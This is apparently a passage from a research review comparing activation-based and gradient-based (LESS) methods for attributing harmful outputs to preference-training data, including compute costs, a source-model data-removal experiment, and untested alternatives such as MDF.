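Xiao and Aranguri conclude that activations outperform gradients, but each method did better in three of the six comparisons. Activations did better with 30,000 pairs, and LESS, the gradient method, did better with 12,000. Several gaps are small, and the reported error ranges cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. The difference in compute is clearer, with activations taking 12 processor-hours and LESS taking 128.

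They also used the rankings to compare the 20 language models that the preferred answers came from, and removed all the data from the four models most overrepresented among the top-ranked pairs. The harmful rate fell to 2.3% with the activation ranking and 3.3% with LESS. All these results are attributions rather than forecasts, because the target answers came from the model after preference training.

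Neither MDF nor the 100-step trial has been comparably tested against gradient similarity. Wang and colleagues compared MDF with keyword searches, GPT-4o's judgement of the data, and random vectors. Luo and colleagues compared their predictor mainly with other ways of using early training, dataset statistics or smaller models. The runs Luo and colleagues have already finished would make a good test. One could measure the gradient similarity between each dataset and a sample of MMLU questions, then check whether adding it to the other 24 measurements reduces the predictor's error.
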